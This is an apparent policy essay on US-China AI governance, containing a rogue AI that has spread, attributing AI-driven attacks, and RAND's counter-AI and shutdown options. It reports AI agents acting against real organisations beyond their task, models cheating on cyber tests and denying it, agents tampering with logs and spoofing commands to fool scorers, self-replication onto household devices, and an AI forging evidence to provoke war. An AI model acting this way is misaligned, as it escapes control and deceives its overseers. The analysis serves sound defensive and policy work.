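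These statements are compatible if Trump means that he would accept American safeguards but not international ones. But he gave no details of the safeguards, and he has not always taken the danger seriously. In September he called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax", according to Financial Express. Before his summit with Xi that month, he said both he and China wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The two governments nevertheless agreed to set up their incident channel.

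Limits that bind both countries equally would leave the American lead roughly where it was, so his fear of falling behind is a good argument only against limits that bind the United States alone. The harder problem is whether Washington could tell if China was complying.

The United States does cooperate with countries it chooses. On 15 November it signed a declaration with nine partners, including India, Japan and the United Kingdom, on protecting sensitive technologies, critical infrastructure and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. Such a group could share defences against a rogue AI without giving China any power, but it would have no authority over copies of the AI running in China.

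### China's national measures

China is publicly more enthusiastic about cooperation. At the Shenzhen meeting, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on preventing AI security risks, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But China has also been making its own preparations, so Trump's claim that it has no guardrails is wrong, at least on paper.

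In February 2025 the Chinese government released a new National Emergency Response Plan. It lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics as possible emergencies that call for "mass monitoring and prevention". *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) interprets this as a sign that the authorities are thinking seriously about AI catastrophes, meaning events as destructive as a major natural disaster. That is plausible, but the listing does not show that anyone has rehearsed a response.

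China also has an AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in September 2024 by TC260, a national standards committee. It covers many ordinary risks, such as biased outputs and leaked data, and the possibility that AI could one day copy itself and try to take control from people. The framework offers guidance to developers and users but has no penalties of its own.

China and the United States are both preparing for AI emergencies while keeping the controls under national authority. Their plans could interfere with each other. For instance, if Chinese officials disconnected a network to contain an escaped agent, American investigators might lose the traffic they needed to trace it.

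### Doubts about national rules

A government can set its own rules without foreign consent, but it needs domestic support. To gauge the chances of such support, RAND asked 24 US-based experts to assess 11 categories of measure for reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*). It used a Delphi study, in which the panel answered questions over three online rounds in January and February 2025 and could reconsider its answers.

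The experts considered most of the categories uncertain in both desirability and feasibility, and had become more sceptical about feasibility by the end. They saw most promise in voluntary safety standards and in incentives to find and disclose risks, and least in mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors. They also thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues therefore suggest steps that do not need federal action, such as disclosure programmes and legal protection for researchers.

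The panel was small and entirely American, and it met before the 2026 breaches. It assessed ways of influencing developers, so its doubts do not apply to backup power or trained response teams. But the study gives reason to doubt that national rules are an easy substitute for a treaty. The panel had least confidence in the compulsory measures, and a developer that wants to hide an escaped agent is unlikely to report it voluntarily.

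### The argument against racing

A more basic objection to combining national control with an effort to get ahead is that racing is against a country's own interests, even if it wins. The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue this in *Against racing to AGI*, published in July 2025.

The philosophers start with the racing view, which they oppose. It assumes that AGI would let whoever controlled it dominate everyone else. Two states can each race or hold back, and the table below rates how good each outcome is for them, with the racing view in the middle column and the philosophers' revised version in the last.

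| What the two states do | Racing view | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 5 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each |

On the racing view, states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whether or not its rival does. A state that races gets a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

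Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign a lower value to a race between two states because racing increases dangers to both, including loss of control and preventive war. If racing makes development twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Safety tests are also of little use if a developer under pressure will not stop when a model fails them.

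Racing alone is less valuable because the leader might not gain lasting dominance. Rivals could steal its model or sabotage its project, and it might lose control of its own AI. Cooperation could reduce the dangers further, which makes mutual restraint more valuable.

In the revised version, each state does best by doing what its rival does. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. That figure is illustrative, because the philosophers intend the numbers only to rank the outcomes.

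The last revision matters most because, if mutual restraint were still worth 3, racing would never leave a state worse off and would leave it better off if the rival raced. The argument therefore depends on cooperation being possible and valuable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that rivals cooperated during the Cold War. For example, American and Soviet experts helped to eradicate smallpox through the same WHO campaign.

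RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* gives a less hopeful model of the United States and China. In its simplest version, where each country chooses once, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but both choose sabotage. Neither model can show which game the two governments are actually playing.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also warn that a country can start a race by preparing for one, because its rival may conclude that restraint is hopeless. In 2025 they did not think a race to AGI had begun. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, and many leading models had published weights. Their view was reasonable then, but Trump's statements in 2026 make it harder to assume that either side expects restraint. The philosophers take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, and Trump describes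 China in roughly those terms.

### Defending without racing

A state can defend itself without racing. It could protect its hospitals and rehearse its response to a loss of control while still accepting limits on AI development. The argument against racing is therefore a weak objection to the Rideout strategy, but a stronger one to the American position, which combines national control with a determination to stay ahead.

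The case for national defences is stronger once an attack is under way, because they still work when a rival lies or does not answer. They do much less to prevent attacks. Better security in Canberra might have kept the agent out of the Medicare files, but it would not have changed how OpenAI tested its models. Governments also have less reason to prevent harm that falls mostly on other countries. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have the better argument on prevention, provided each side has some reason to expect the other to show restraint.

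The Cold War offers some support for combining national and shared defences. The United States sent its first nuclear missile submarine on patrol in 1960 and signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with the Soviet Union in 1972. By then each side could retaliate after a first strike, so cheating by the other was less likely to be fatal. Stronger national defences might make an AI agreement less risky in the same way, but only if they could withstand a rogue AI trying to get past them.

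## Whether shutdowns and defensive AI could stop a rogue system

A government can halt a rogue AI fairly easily if the system runs in one place and the people there cooperate. On 28 July 2026, staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, noticed unusual data transfers during a cyber test. They found that AI agents had been acting against real people and organisations on the internet. Staff contained the agents within about an hour, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

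A system with copies in many countries would be much harder to stop, because no single operator could switch off every copy. Whether a system could spread this way depends on how well it can copy itself.

### Can an AI copy itself?

AISI measures this with RepliBench, a set of 20 tests of the skills a model would need to spread across the internet. The model would have to obtain its own weights and compute, copy itself onto the new machines and stay there. The tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying compute from a cloud provider. AISI found that on 11 of the 20 tests, success rates rose from less than 5% for the best model of early 2023 to more than 60% for two models by the summer of 2025.

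AISI adds that the models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. AISI simplified the tasks and ran them in a sandbox, with simulated payment processors and cloud providers where possible. The models were best at getting money and compute, but struggled to copy themselves and keep their access. AISI also tests each skill separately. It treats failure as evidence that a model cannot replicate, but does not treat success as proof that it can.

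Completing every stage in sequence is much harder than completing any one of them. A model with a 60% chance of success at each of four stages would complete all four only 13% of the time. But with 20 independent attempts, it would have about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Low reliability is therefore good protection only if somebody notices the failed attempts.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, concluded that loss of control would require a combination of abilities "beyond current systems". Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated the evidence for autonomous replication as speculative because the two studies they assessed had conflicting results. Their review came out in October but covers only systems available up to mid-2025. They also point out that responsible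 researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities realistically. For example, researchers could not responsibly release an AI onto the real internet to see whether it spreads.

Newer experiments are more worrying. In May 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reported that models had broken into machines and copied themselves in tests, including along a chain of machines in different places. It warns that containment will become much harder once this works on cheap hardware.

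On 12 October, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published experiments on whether AI models could copy themselves onto cheap household devices such as smart ovens and television boxes, which often have poor security. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (weights) could do many of the steps separately but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, and stronger models completed it in simplified tests without some of the usual security, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. Anthropic estimated that small models could replicate on their own by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, describes such models as cheap and freely available, which means that no developer could withdraw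 them.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's research, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the scenario was reasonable to consider but said nobody yet knows how likely it is. Martin is right that the experiments do not amount to a crisis, since Anthropic did not show an AI spreading by itself across real homes. But safeguards at data centres and in household devices would take years to install, so governments can't wait for such a demonstration before they start.

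Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* reported that Anthropic expects such an AI to spread slowly, perhaps taking days to double in number. If it doubled every three days, one copy would become about a thousand in a month and a million in two. Defenders who noticed early would have weeks to respond, but they would have to be thorough, because removing 90% of the copies would set the AI back by only about ten days.

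### Three last resorts

In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) asks what the United States could do about a rogue AI that had already spread around the world and threatened people on a massive scale. He examines three options that might work globally, at short notice and without other countries' help. The table roughly compares them, and some of its timings are editorial estimates because Vermeer gives few.

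| Option | Time to take effect | Could one state do it alone? | Harm to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | Under an hour for the first blasts, longer for many | Yes, with a large nuclear arsenal | Long power cuts, possibly nuclear war |
| Internet shutdown | About a day through the naming system, longer for cables | Only at home, unless foreign operators help | Loss of banking, emergency and other services |
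| Specialised AI | Unknown, as nobody has built it | Yes, if it enters foreign networks | Damaged systems, perhaps a second rogue AI |

### Electromagnetic pulse

The aim of exploding a nuclear warhead high above the ground would be to wreck the machines the rogue AI runs on, or at least their power supply. The explosion releases radiation that knocks electrons off molecules in the air. The moving electrons produce an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden high voltages in wires and electronics below. At the pulse's full strength of about 50,000 volts per metre, even a one-centimetre antenna would pick up 500 volts, enough to destroy small components.

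The United States saw some of these effects in 1962, when it exploded a 1.45-megaton warhead about 250 miles above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime, according to Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI*. The pulse put out about 300 streetlights in Hawaii, some 900 miles away, and the radiation damaged several satellites. Most of Hawaii's electrical equipment kept working. The test is limited evidence of what a pulse would do today, because Hawaii was too far away to receive its full strength and modern microchips are more delicate than the electronics of 1962.

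Vermeer thinks the only way to find out would be to set off a real pulse. Buildings give some protection. Metal walls without windows would reduce the field to a tenth of its strength, and concrete and masonry would also weaken it. Large data centres may therefore be among the better-protected targets. Power lines are much more exposed, because long wires pick up more of the pulse. An attack might leave many of the AI's machines intact while cutting off electricity to the hospitals, water companies and engineers that people would need to fight the AI.

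The pulse is also strongest over a fairly small area. Vermeer estimates that the pulse from one warhead would exceed three-quarters of its full strength over about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 warheads, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The attacker could not set them all off at once, because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each explosion, and nobody knows how long.

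The launches would look like the start of a nuclear war to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate before they heard an explanation. Vermeer concludes that a pulse may not be viable. If authorities knew which data centres the AI was using, they could do better by cutting power to those centres.

### Shutting down the internet

The purpose of an internet shutdown would be to stop a rogue AI from making more copies of itself and coordinating the ones it had. This is difficult because the internet has no centre. It joins about 200,000 separately run networks, and when one link fails, routers look for another path. Vermeer considers three ways of interrupting the internet.

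The first method uses the announcements that networks send each other about which addresses they can reach. If all the largest backbone companies withdrew their announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But many of these companies are outside the United States, and automatic monitoring might restore the announcements.

Another way is to shut down the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations, nine of them American, run its 13 root servers, so the United States has more influence here. Many networks keep local copies of its records, so names would keep working for about a day. Vermeer also doubts that a capable AI would need names, which mainly help people.

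Engineers could also disconnect the equipment. More than 600 submarine cables are in use or planned, and networks exchange traffic at more than a thousand sites. Traffic is concentrated at a few of these sites, and Vermeer thinks disabling the top 10 to 20 and some key groups of cables could disrupt most of it. The remaining traffic could still travel over satellites, domestic lines and the private cables of large technology companies. A fuller disconnection would need thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and nearly every government would have to agree.

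A single country can cut itself off from the internet more easily. In January 2011 the Egyptian government ordered the country's few internet providers to stop service, and nearly all of Egypt was offline for five days. A country might do the same to keep a rogue AI out, but it would need to act before a copy arrived.

Even a complete internet shutdown would leave every existing copy of the AI running on its machine. People would then have to find and delete the copies without using the internet to coordinate. Meanwhile, payments, traffic control and parts of the emergency services might fail. Vermeer told Vox that people propose "wild options as viable possibilities", and his paper gives little reason to think a global shutdown is viable.

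He suggests that governments might combine the options, using a specialised counter-AI first, then an internet shutdown to limit further spread, and a pulse only if everything else failed. But without the internet, the counter-AI could not reach more rogue copies, and its operators might lose contact with it.

### Counter-AI

Vermeer thinks specialised AI is more likely to work than the other two options, but he calls it highly speculative. He means narrow systems with little or no freedom to act on goals of their own. These systems could find and delete the rogue AI's copies, compete with them for computing power, and repair the weaknesses that let the copies spread. His paper covers only the first two uses.

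He calls the version that deletes copies "hunter/killer AI". It would search for signs of the rogue AI, such as known files or unexplained processor use, and delete any copy it found. Antivirus software already does this with known malicious programs. A rogue AI that adapts to each machine would be harder to recognise, so the hunter/killer AI would have to adapt too.

The hunter would need to be good at breaking into computers, capable enough to defeat the rogue AI, and still under human control. Vermeer suspects that the last two requirements may conflict, because limits that keep a hunter obedient could make it too slow or too weak. But the hunter would have a large advantage, because governments and companies could give it whole data centres to run in, while the rogue AI might have to collect computing power from many scattered and defended machines.

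Vermeer calls the version that competes for computing power "digital vermin", a concept he credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist. These programs would copy themselves from machine to machine and fill each one with useless calculations, leaving the rogue AI little to run on. Vermeer would ideally include a way to kill the programs after the crisis, but the rogue AI might discover it and use it against them.

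Digital vermin would also take computing power away from the machine's owner. If a rogue AI and a swarm of vermin competed for a hospital's server, the hospital might be unable to open its patients' records. That disruption could be justified to stop a catastrophe, but the owner would still need a replacement system.

Repairing software flaws is the least aggressive job a counter-AI could do, because it would not need to break into anything. It could look for flaws in widely used software and write repairs, which the software's makers would send out as ordinary updates. The work would have to start before the crisis, and it would not protect old devices that no longer receive updates, such as many cheap television boxes.

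A counter-AI would also go out of date quickly. AISI tracks the length of the cyber tasks, measured in human working time, that leading models can complete with 80% reliability. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, and two later models did much better than the trend. At the estimated rate, a counter-AI built on a year-old model could handle tasks only about a sixth as long as a rogue AI built on a new one. A government would have to keep rebuilding and retesting a counter-AI it might never need.

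A well-meant defensive program much simpler than a counter-AI has already caused harm. In August 2003, while a worm called Blaster was spreading among Windows computers, somebody released a second worm, Welchia, to remove it. Welchia entered computers through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, tried to install Microsoft's patch, and was set to delete itself on a certain date. But it searched so aggressively for other machines that it clogged networks, and it interrupted the US State Department's checks on visa applicants. Welchia's author could in principle have predicted this with better testing because the worm followed fixed instructions, but a counter-AI that made its own decisions would be harder to test.

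### A defender that escapes control

Recent tests give some reason to fear that a counter-AI would exceed its orders. In AISI's July test, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. If a counter-AI's agents did so at the same rate, about 80 in a force of 1,000 would exceed their instructions. AISI had given its agents open internet access and turned off some safety filters, so the figure does not apply to ordinary AI products, but a counter-AI would probably need similar freedom.

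Operators might also be unable to trust a counter-AI's reports. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models cheated when AISI set them cyber tasks, and that most did not admit it when questioned. A counter-AI might similarly say it had cleaned a machine when it had only found a way to pass the test for a clean one. Someone else would have to check the machine, preferably with a different tool.

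Vermeer mentions guardrail AI, other AI systems that watch the hunter and block dangerous actions, but worries that they could make the hunter ineffective. Operators could instead restrict where the hunter works. It might act quickly and without approval for each step on machines whose owners had agreed, but only report what it found everywhere else. This would leave some copies of the rogue AI alone for longer, but a mistake by the hunter would do less damage.

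### Entering other people's networks

A rogue AI would also spread to machines whose owners had not agreed to let a counter-AI in. To delete every copy, the counter-AI might have to break into a factory's computers in one country and a bank's in another, perhaps without either government's permission. The break-ins could be illegal in both countries, and a mistake could stop production or payments.

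Police have solved this problem with ordinary malicious software. In 2024 French authorities began removing a spying program called PlugX from infected computers through a server that the security company Sekoia had taken over. Sekoia's method let each country decide whether to have the computers on its territory cleaned. The FBI obtained court warrants and removed PlugX from about 4,200 computers in the United States. This is a good model for getting consent, but the process took months. It also relied on the infected computers contacting a server for instructions, so that one command could make PlugX delete itself. A rogue AI of the kind Anthropic describes would have no such server.

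Third, a rival would have good reason to see a counter-AI as a cyberweapon. AISI calls AI's cyber abilities "inherently dual-use", because the same skills serve attack and defence. A program that can enter a power company's computers to delete a rogue AI could also shut down the company, perhaps with only a change to its instructions. If a state built such a program in secret, its rivals might build their own to attack with. Letting them inspect it to calm their fears would show them which software flaws it used.

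### Building one together

Joint development would ease some of these fears. If American and Chinese engineers wrote the program together, each government would know what the program could do, and neither would be surprised to find it running. The two sides could agree beforehand on what counts as a copy of the rogue AI. The program could also operate in both countries under one set of permissions.

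A joint counter-AI would require each government to reveal some of its best methods for breaking into computers, which the other could then use elsewhere. Like shared detection software, it would have the same blind spots in every country that used it. An intruder who stole the program could study the defences of all those countries.

States could avoid much of this by building their own counter-AIs to a shared specification. They would agree on how the programs should behave without sharing how they work inside. For example, the specification could require each counter-AI to:

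- work only in its own country unless another government invites it in;
- identify itself with a code that other governments can check;
- delete only programs that match an agreed description;
- keep a record that outside investigators can read;
- stop after 72 hours unless its operators renew their permission.

Different teams building counter-AIs would make different mistakes, so one country's counter-AI might find copies of the rogue AI that another's missed. Governments would need to share little more than descriptions of the rogue AI, which they might want to include in a warning anyway. Countries that could not build a counter-AI could choose which other country's to allow into their systems.

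The programs would still need to recognise each other. Otherwise, a Chinese counter-AI might mistake an American one for the intruder, since both would be searching through networks and neither would be familiar to the other, and the two could fight. Joint exercises in a sealed test network might reveal this problem before a crisis. But they wouldn't prove that a government had no second, secret version without the limits, so separate programs are safer to share but leave more room for suspicion.

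### Fail-safes at data centres and cloud providers

All three of Vermeer's options would be used after an AI had spread. A fail-safe at a data centre could act earlier and do far less damage. Vermeer excludes local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, from his analysis because they lack global reach, but he thinks they are probably critical to an overall strategy.

A fail-safe that only cuts grid power would not stop most large data centres, because they have batteries and generators. A good fail-safe would let the operator shut off this backup power too, or instead disconnect the building from outside networks and leave the machines on for investigators. The controls should be on a separate system that no AI running in the building can reach, and someone has to be there to use them. Letting the operator isolate one customer, one network or the whole building would provide some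 of the flexibility that Somani and colleagues recommend.

Cloud providers are especially well placed to help stop a rogue system because they rent out machines in many countries and can suspend a customer's account in all of them at once. The AISI results suggest that checks by these providers would be the most valuable, since the models were better at obtaining compute than at copying themselves onto it. But AISI's tasks included passing identity checks, so providers could not rely on those alone. They could also look for unexplained changes in how a customer uses the machines and require a second person to approve large new orders.

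Such fail-safes would do less harm than a pulse or a global shutdown, but they could still hurt people if, for example, a hospital's records were on the same machines as the suspect program. Providers could reduce this danger by keeping essential services in separate groups of machines and, if there was time, moving them elsewhere before a shutdown. They would need to rehearse this, because an untested fail-safe may fail or switch off the wrong customers.

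A fail-safe also works only where it is installed. A rogue AI might find a provider without one, or run on household devices like those in Anthropic's experiments, which have far less computing power than a data centre. Gulf News reported that a model with nine billion parameters ran on eight of the nine device types tested, but the most advanced models are far too large for a television box. Fail-safes at data centres might therefore not prevent a rogue AI from surviving, but they could keep it from running the most capable models at scale. This protection will weaken if small models become more capable.

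Anthropic also warned that an AI on household devices might go on to target processors in data centres. Owners and manufacturers could make household devices harder to take over with ordinary security, such as better passwords and longer support for old products. This would be slow, dull work spread over thousands of companies, but it would also help against criminals.

Another approach is to protect whatever a rogue AI might attack. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, argue that even a superintelligence would have to obey the limits of computation, information theory and physics. An example is a fibre-optic link with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. A power station can send readings out over this link, but even a superintelligence could not send commands back along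 the same fibre. The station's staff would have to prevent any other connections, and somebody could still deceive them into opening one.

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a reply to the RAND report on which Vermeer and Heitzenrater's article draws, points out that such defences, if they worked, would protect people from a superintelligence that obeyed a hostile government or a company trying to take over, as well as from one that nobody controlled. Containing an AI inside a laboratory does not protect against people who would deliberately use it in these ways.

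Vermeer puts more weight on prevention and on planning with other countries. He limited his study to what the United States could do alone and quickly, and found no reliable option. He argues that if governments agreed on their roles in advance, they could combine many local and national measures, with less collateral damage than one global action. The agreement would have to cover whose requests a cloud company with data centres in several countries must obey, and how the company could confirm that a request was genuine.

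## Telling a rogue AI from an attack by another state

Containing a rogue AI that has spread abroad requires help from other countries, and no government will ask for help from a country it thinks is attacking it. If Washington believes Beijing ordered an attack, it will hide what it knows, prepare its forces and perhaps strike back. If it believes nobody ordered the attack, it will want Chinese engineers to shut down machines that Americans cannot reach.

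Governments may have little time to tell a rogue AI from an attack by another state. According to AsiaOne, American and Chinese security experts warned in September 2026 that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave either government with minutes to judge whether the other had attacked. Tracing the agents behind the Hugging Face break-in took nine days, even though both companies involved were American and neither was hiding from the other.

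### The Robot Insurgency exercises

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises put players in this position. Smith and colleagues ran the scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Each session lasted two hours and had at least ten players, who needed no preparation. They played members of the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president in a crisis, while a facilitator played the national security adviser.

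In turn 1, a cyberattack has hit self-driving cars, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and intelligence reports describe similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players must advise the president on how to respond, and the options include military action and shutting down digital systems.

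Turn 2 takes place a week later. Investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controls, which have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. The agents do not communicate, and their motives are unknown. The players reconsider their earlier advice and decide what to recommend.

The groups differed a good deal in experience. "Principals" in the table are senior decision-makers, and the analysts came from RAND and other research organisations.

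| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Analysts filled about two-thirds of the places. Only the last group consisted entirely of people with government experience, and three-quarters of the third group were junior analysts.

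In every run the players argued about who was responsible, because the best response depended on the culprit. They would have treated a Chinese attack as an act of war and moved to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. They wanted to respond to terrorists with a broad coalition that included China, and to a rogue AI by working with China at once to lock down networks before the agents spread. They did not think the United States could mobilise against China around Taiwan while collaborating closely with it.

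They also worried about further attacks, and this uncertainty pushed them towards more aggressive responses. Slow attribution is therefore dangerous, because the pressure to act grows while investigators are still working.

Whatever the cause, the players wanted to strengthen cyber defences around critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. RAND calls these "no-regret" responses, though they carry some risk. Engineers who isolate a data centre in a hurry may lose records that would identify the attacker. If Washington strengthened its command systems during a crisis, Beijing might think it was preparing for war.

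### What the players lacked

The players wanted a quick and reliable way to find out whose agents they were facing and whether the attack was accidental or deliberate. They noted that most AI expertise is in private companies, so the government might need the laboratories' help to analyse a model. It would also depend on the owners of the affected networks to tell it what the agents were doing.

All four groups considered it vital to cooperate with China against a rogue AI and wanted a back channel to Beijing on the subject before any crisis. About a year and a half after the first exercises, the two governments agreed to set up an incident channel, but it still lacks agreed rules. The players also asked for targeted shutdowns, backup systems for services such as finance and healthcare, and ways to attack the rogue AI itself. One group pointed out that officials would need secure communications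 because the agents might have compromised ordinary telephone and internet links.

The players also asked for options to deter China and other states from taking advantage of the emergency. This request is hard to reconcile with the back channel, because ships sent as a deterrent would look just as threatening to China if it had done nothing and was considering whether to help.

Four runs are too few to predict what a real government would do. All the players were on the American side, so they never had to persuade a suspicious Chinese government or respond to its denial. The organisers made small changes between runs, but the story followed a fixed script, so players who recommended moving forces towards Taiwan did not find out how China would have reacted.

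The players also didn't have to work out who controlled the agents, which would be the hardest problem in a real crisis. In turn 2 they learned as a fact that nobody did, whereas a real president would get an intelligence assessment that might be wrong. The exercises are good evidence that American choices would depend heavily on attribution, but they provide no evidence about whether two rival governments could agree on it.

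### Four explanations for one attack

Suppose AI agents on American servers are breaking into Chinese power companies. The agents could have exceeded their task by accident, with their operators still able to stop them. A thief could be directing a stolen model. The US government could have ordered the attack. Or the agents could be a rogue AI.

*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of recommendations for the two governments, similarly distinguishes between an autonomous system that malfunctions, stolen weights that spread, and a compromised system that attacks infrastructure. It calls for American officials to be able to quickly reach Chinese counterparts with technical knowledge in any of these cases. Technical staff could at least ask questions that would be hard to answer with a false story.

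Signs that an AI carried out an attack would reveal little about who, if anyone, was behind it. According to AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One*, the FBI warned in November 2026 that hackers were using ARTEX, an open-source AI tool that automates break-ins. Similar traces could therefore come from a criminal, a state or a system that nobody controls.

Investigators would have to look at what lay behind the attack. The table gives an editorial view of what they might find in each case.

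| Evidence | Accident | Theft | Order | Rogue AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | A legitimate task that went too far | Instructions from an outsider | Instructions from officials or contractors | Agents evading controls or commands to stop |
| Model weights | Copy on the developer's systems | Copy outside the developer's control | Copy in government hands | Copies the model made itself |
| Compute records | The developer's usual account | False names or hijacked machines | State facilities or front companies | Machines the AI rented or took over |
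| Developer's testimony | Staff knew of the task and can stop it | Staff report a break-in | Staff deny involvement or say nothing | Staff tried to stop it and failed |

**Logs** record the instructions an agent received and the actions it took. The developer holds the most useful ones, but the victim and any cloud company in between have their own. In the Hugging Face case, investigators used the agents' written reasoning to trace the attack to the test the agents were taking. But a government could forge or edit a log, or hand over only the harmless parts.

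Agents can also falsify logs. The outside investigators found attempts to tamper with logs and to "spoof" commands, making an agent appear to run one instruction while it ran another. Spoofing appeared in roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, according to AND Magazine. The agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer rather than people. Still, a Chinese analyst who received such logs would have to consider that the company or its agents might have altered them. China would trust its own logs more, but those would show what reached its networks, not who sent it.

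The developer has the **model weights**, and so can anyone else if the developer has published them. If Chinese engineers found a copy of the model on a power company's server, they could calculate a fingerprint, a short code derived from the file, and compare it with the developer's. A match would identify the model, and the developer would not have to reveal the weights. But changing even one number in the file changes the fingerprint, so a retrained copy would not match.

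A match also identifies only the model, not the person running it. If Washington blamed a thief, Beijing could suspect that the thief worked for Washington. There may also be no copy to find, as in July, when the models ran on OpenAI's machines and Hugging Face saw only what they did to its servers.

**Compute records** show which account rented a machine, who paid and how heavily the customer used it. Cloud companies and data centres hold these records, often in several countries. The records might help investigators distinguish a government facility from a collection of hijacked servers, but intelligence services, like thieves, rent machines under false names. A rival state might also expect a cloud company to protect the company's own government. The same records could help inspectors check promises about AI development, if states agreed on access.

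The developer's staff can testify about what they asked the model to do and whether they tried to stop it. But they may know less than outsiders expect, as OpenAI's staff did during the July break-in, and they may want to protect their company from lawsuits or their government from blame.

Beijing would hardly regard an American developer as neutral. In November 2026, Zvi's newsletter *AI #195* listed a partnership between OpenAI and NATO among the week's news. Washington would doubt a Chinese developer just as much, because China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to help with state intelligence work.

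All this evidence can more easily prove that a government gave an order than that it did not. One authentic message from an official naming the target would prove there was an order, but even a complete set of innocent-looking logs would not rule out an order given in conversation.

### Evidence that misleads both sides

A rogue AI might itself produce false evidence. Ankit Panda, who writes about nuclear weapons, explores this danger in *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (2026). A catalytic nuclear war is a war between two nuclear states that a third party sets off or makes worse. Strategists have usually imagined the third party as a smaller nuclear state, an ally or a terrorist group. Panda suggests that it could be an AI that earns enough money to pay for its own compute and keeps running without human help.

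Such an AI might attack one country and plant evidence blaming another, perhaps because the two were about to restrict the computing power it relied on. It might forge messages between their governments during a crisis. Panda also imagines it posing online as a human expert on a country's missiles. After building a reputation for accuracy, it could publish invented evidence that the country had moved nuclear warheads to a forward base, and a rival's intelligence analysts might believe it.

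Panda presents these cases as speculation, and most of them require an AI to plan an elaborate deception. One requires only that a frightened government detect a rogue AI during a crisis, be unable to prove where it came from, and conclude that its adversary controls the AI. This could happen without the AI touching a nuclear system or intending a war.

A government's own AI tools can also wrongly implicate another state. Al Bayan's *خطأ خوارزمي قد يشعل حرباً* recounts a case from an analysis in *The National Interest*, which it dates to 26 September 2026. An AI-assisted intelligence report misidentified a Chinese ship in the Middle East and claimed that it was carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship, but senior officials discovered the error in time. A ship moves slowly, and officials would have much less time to check if an AI tool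 wrongly attributed an attack on the power grid to China.

### The rogue AI as an excuse

A government that had ordered an attack could blame it on a rogue AI. If the victim believed this, it would not retaliate, and it might even share details of its defences to help find the AI.

States have disguised cyberattacks before. In June 2017 a program called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. It looked like ransomware, which criminals use to lock files and demand payment, but it had no working way to unlock them. Almost eight months later, the United States and the United Kingdom publicly blamed the Russian military, and Russia denied it. A state could disguise an attack better as the work of a rogue AI than as the work of a criminal gang, because nobody would expect the police to find a culprit.

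A government that used this excuse, however, would be admitting that it could not control AI on its own territory. Other states might demand that it close its laboratories, and a rival that believed in MAIM would have a reason to sabotage them. These risks should discourage a country with a large AI industry more than one that attacked with somebody else's published model. A government that feared missile strikes in retaliation might still use the excuse.

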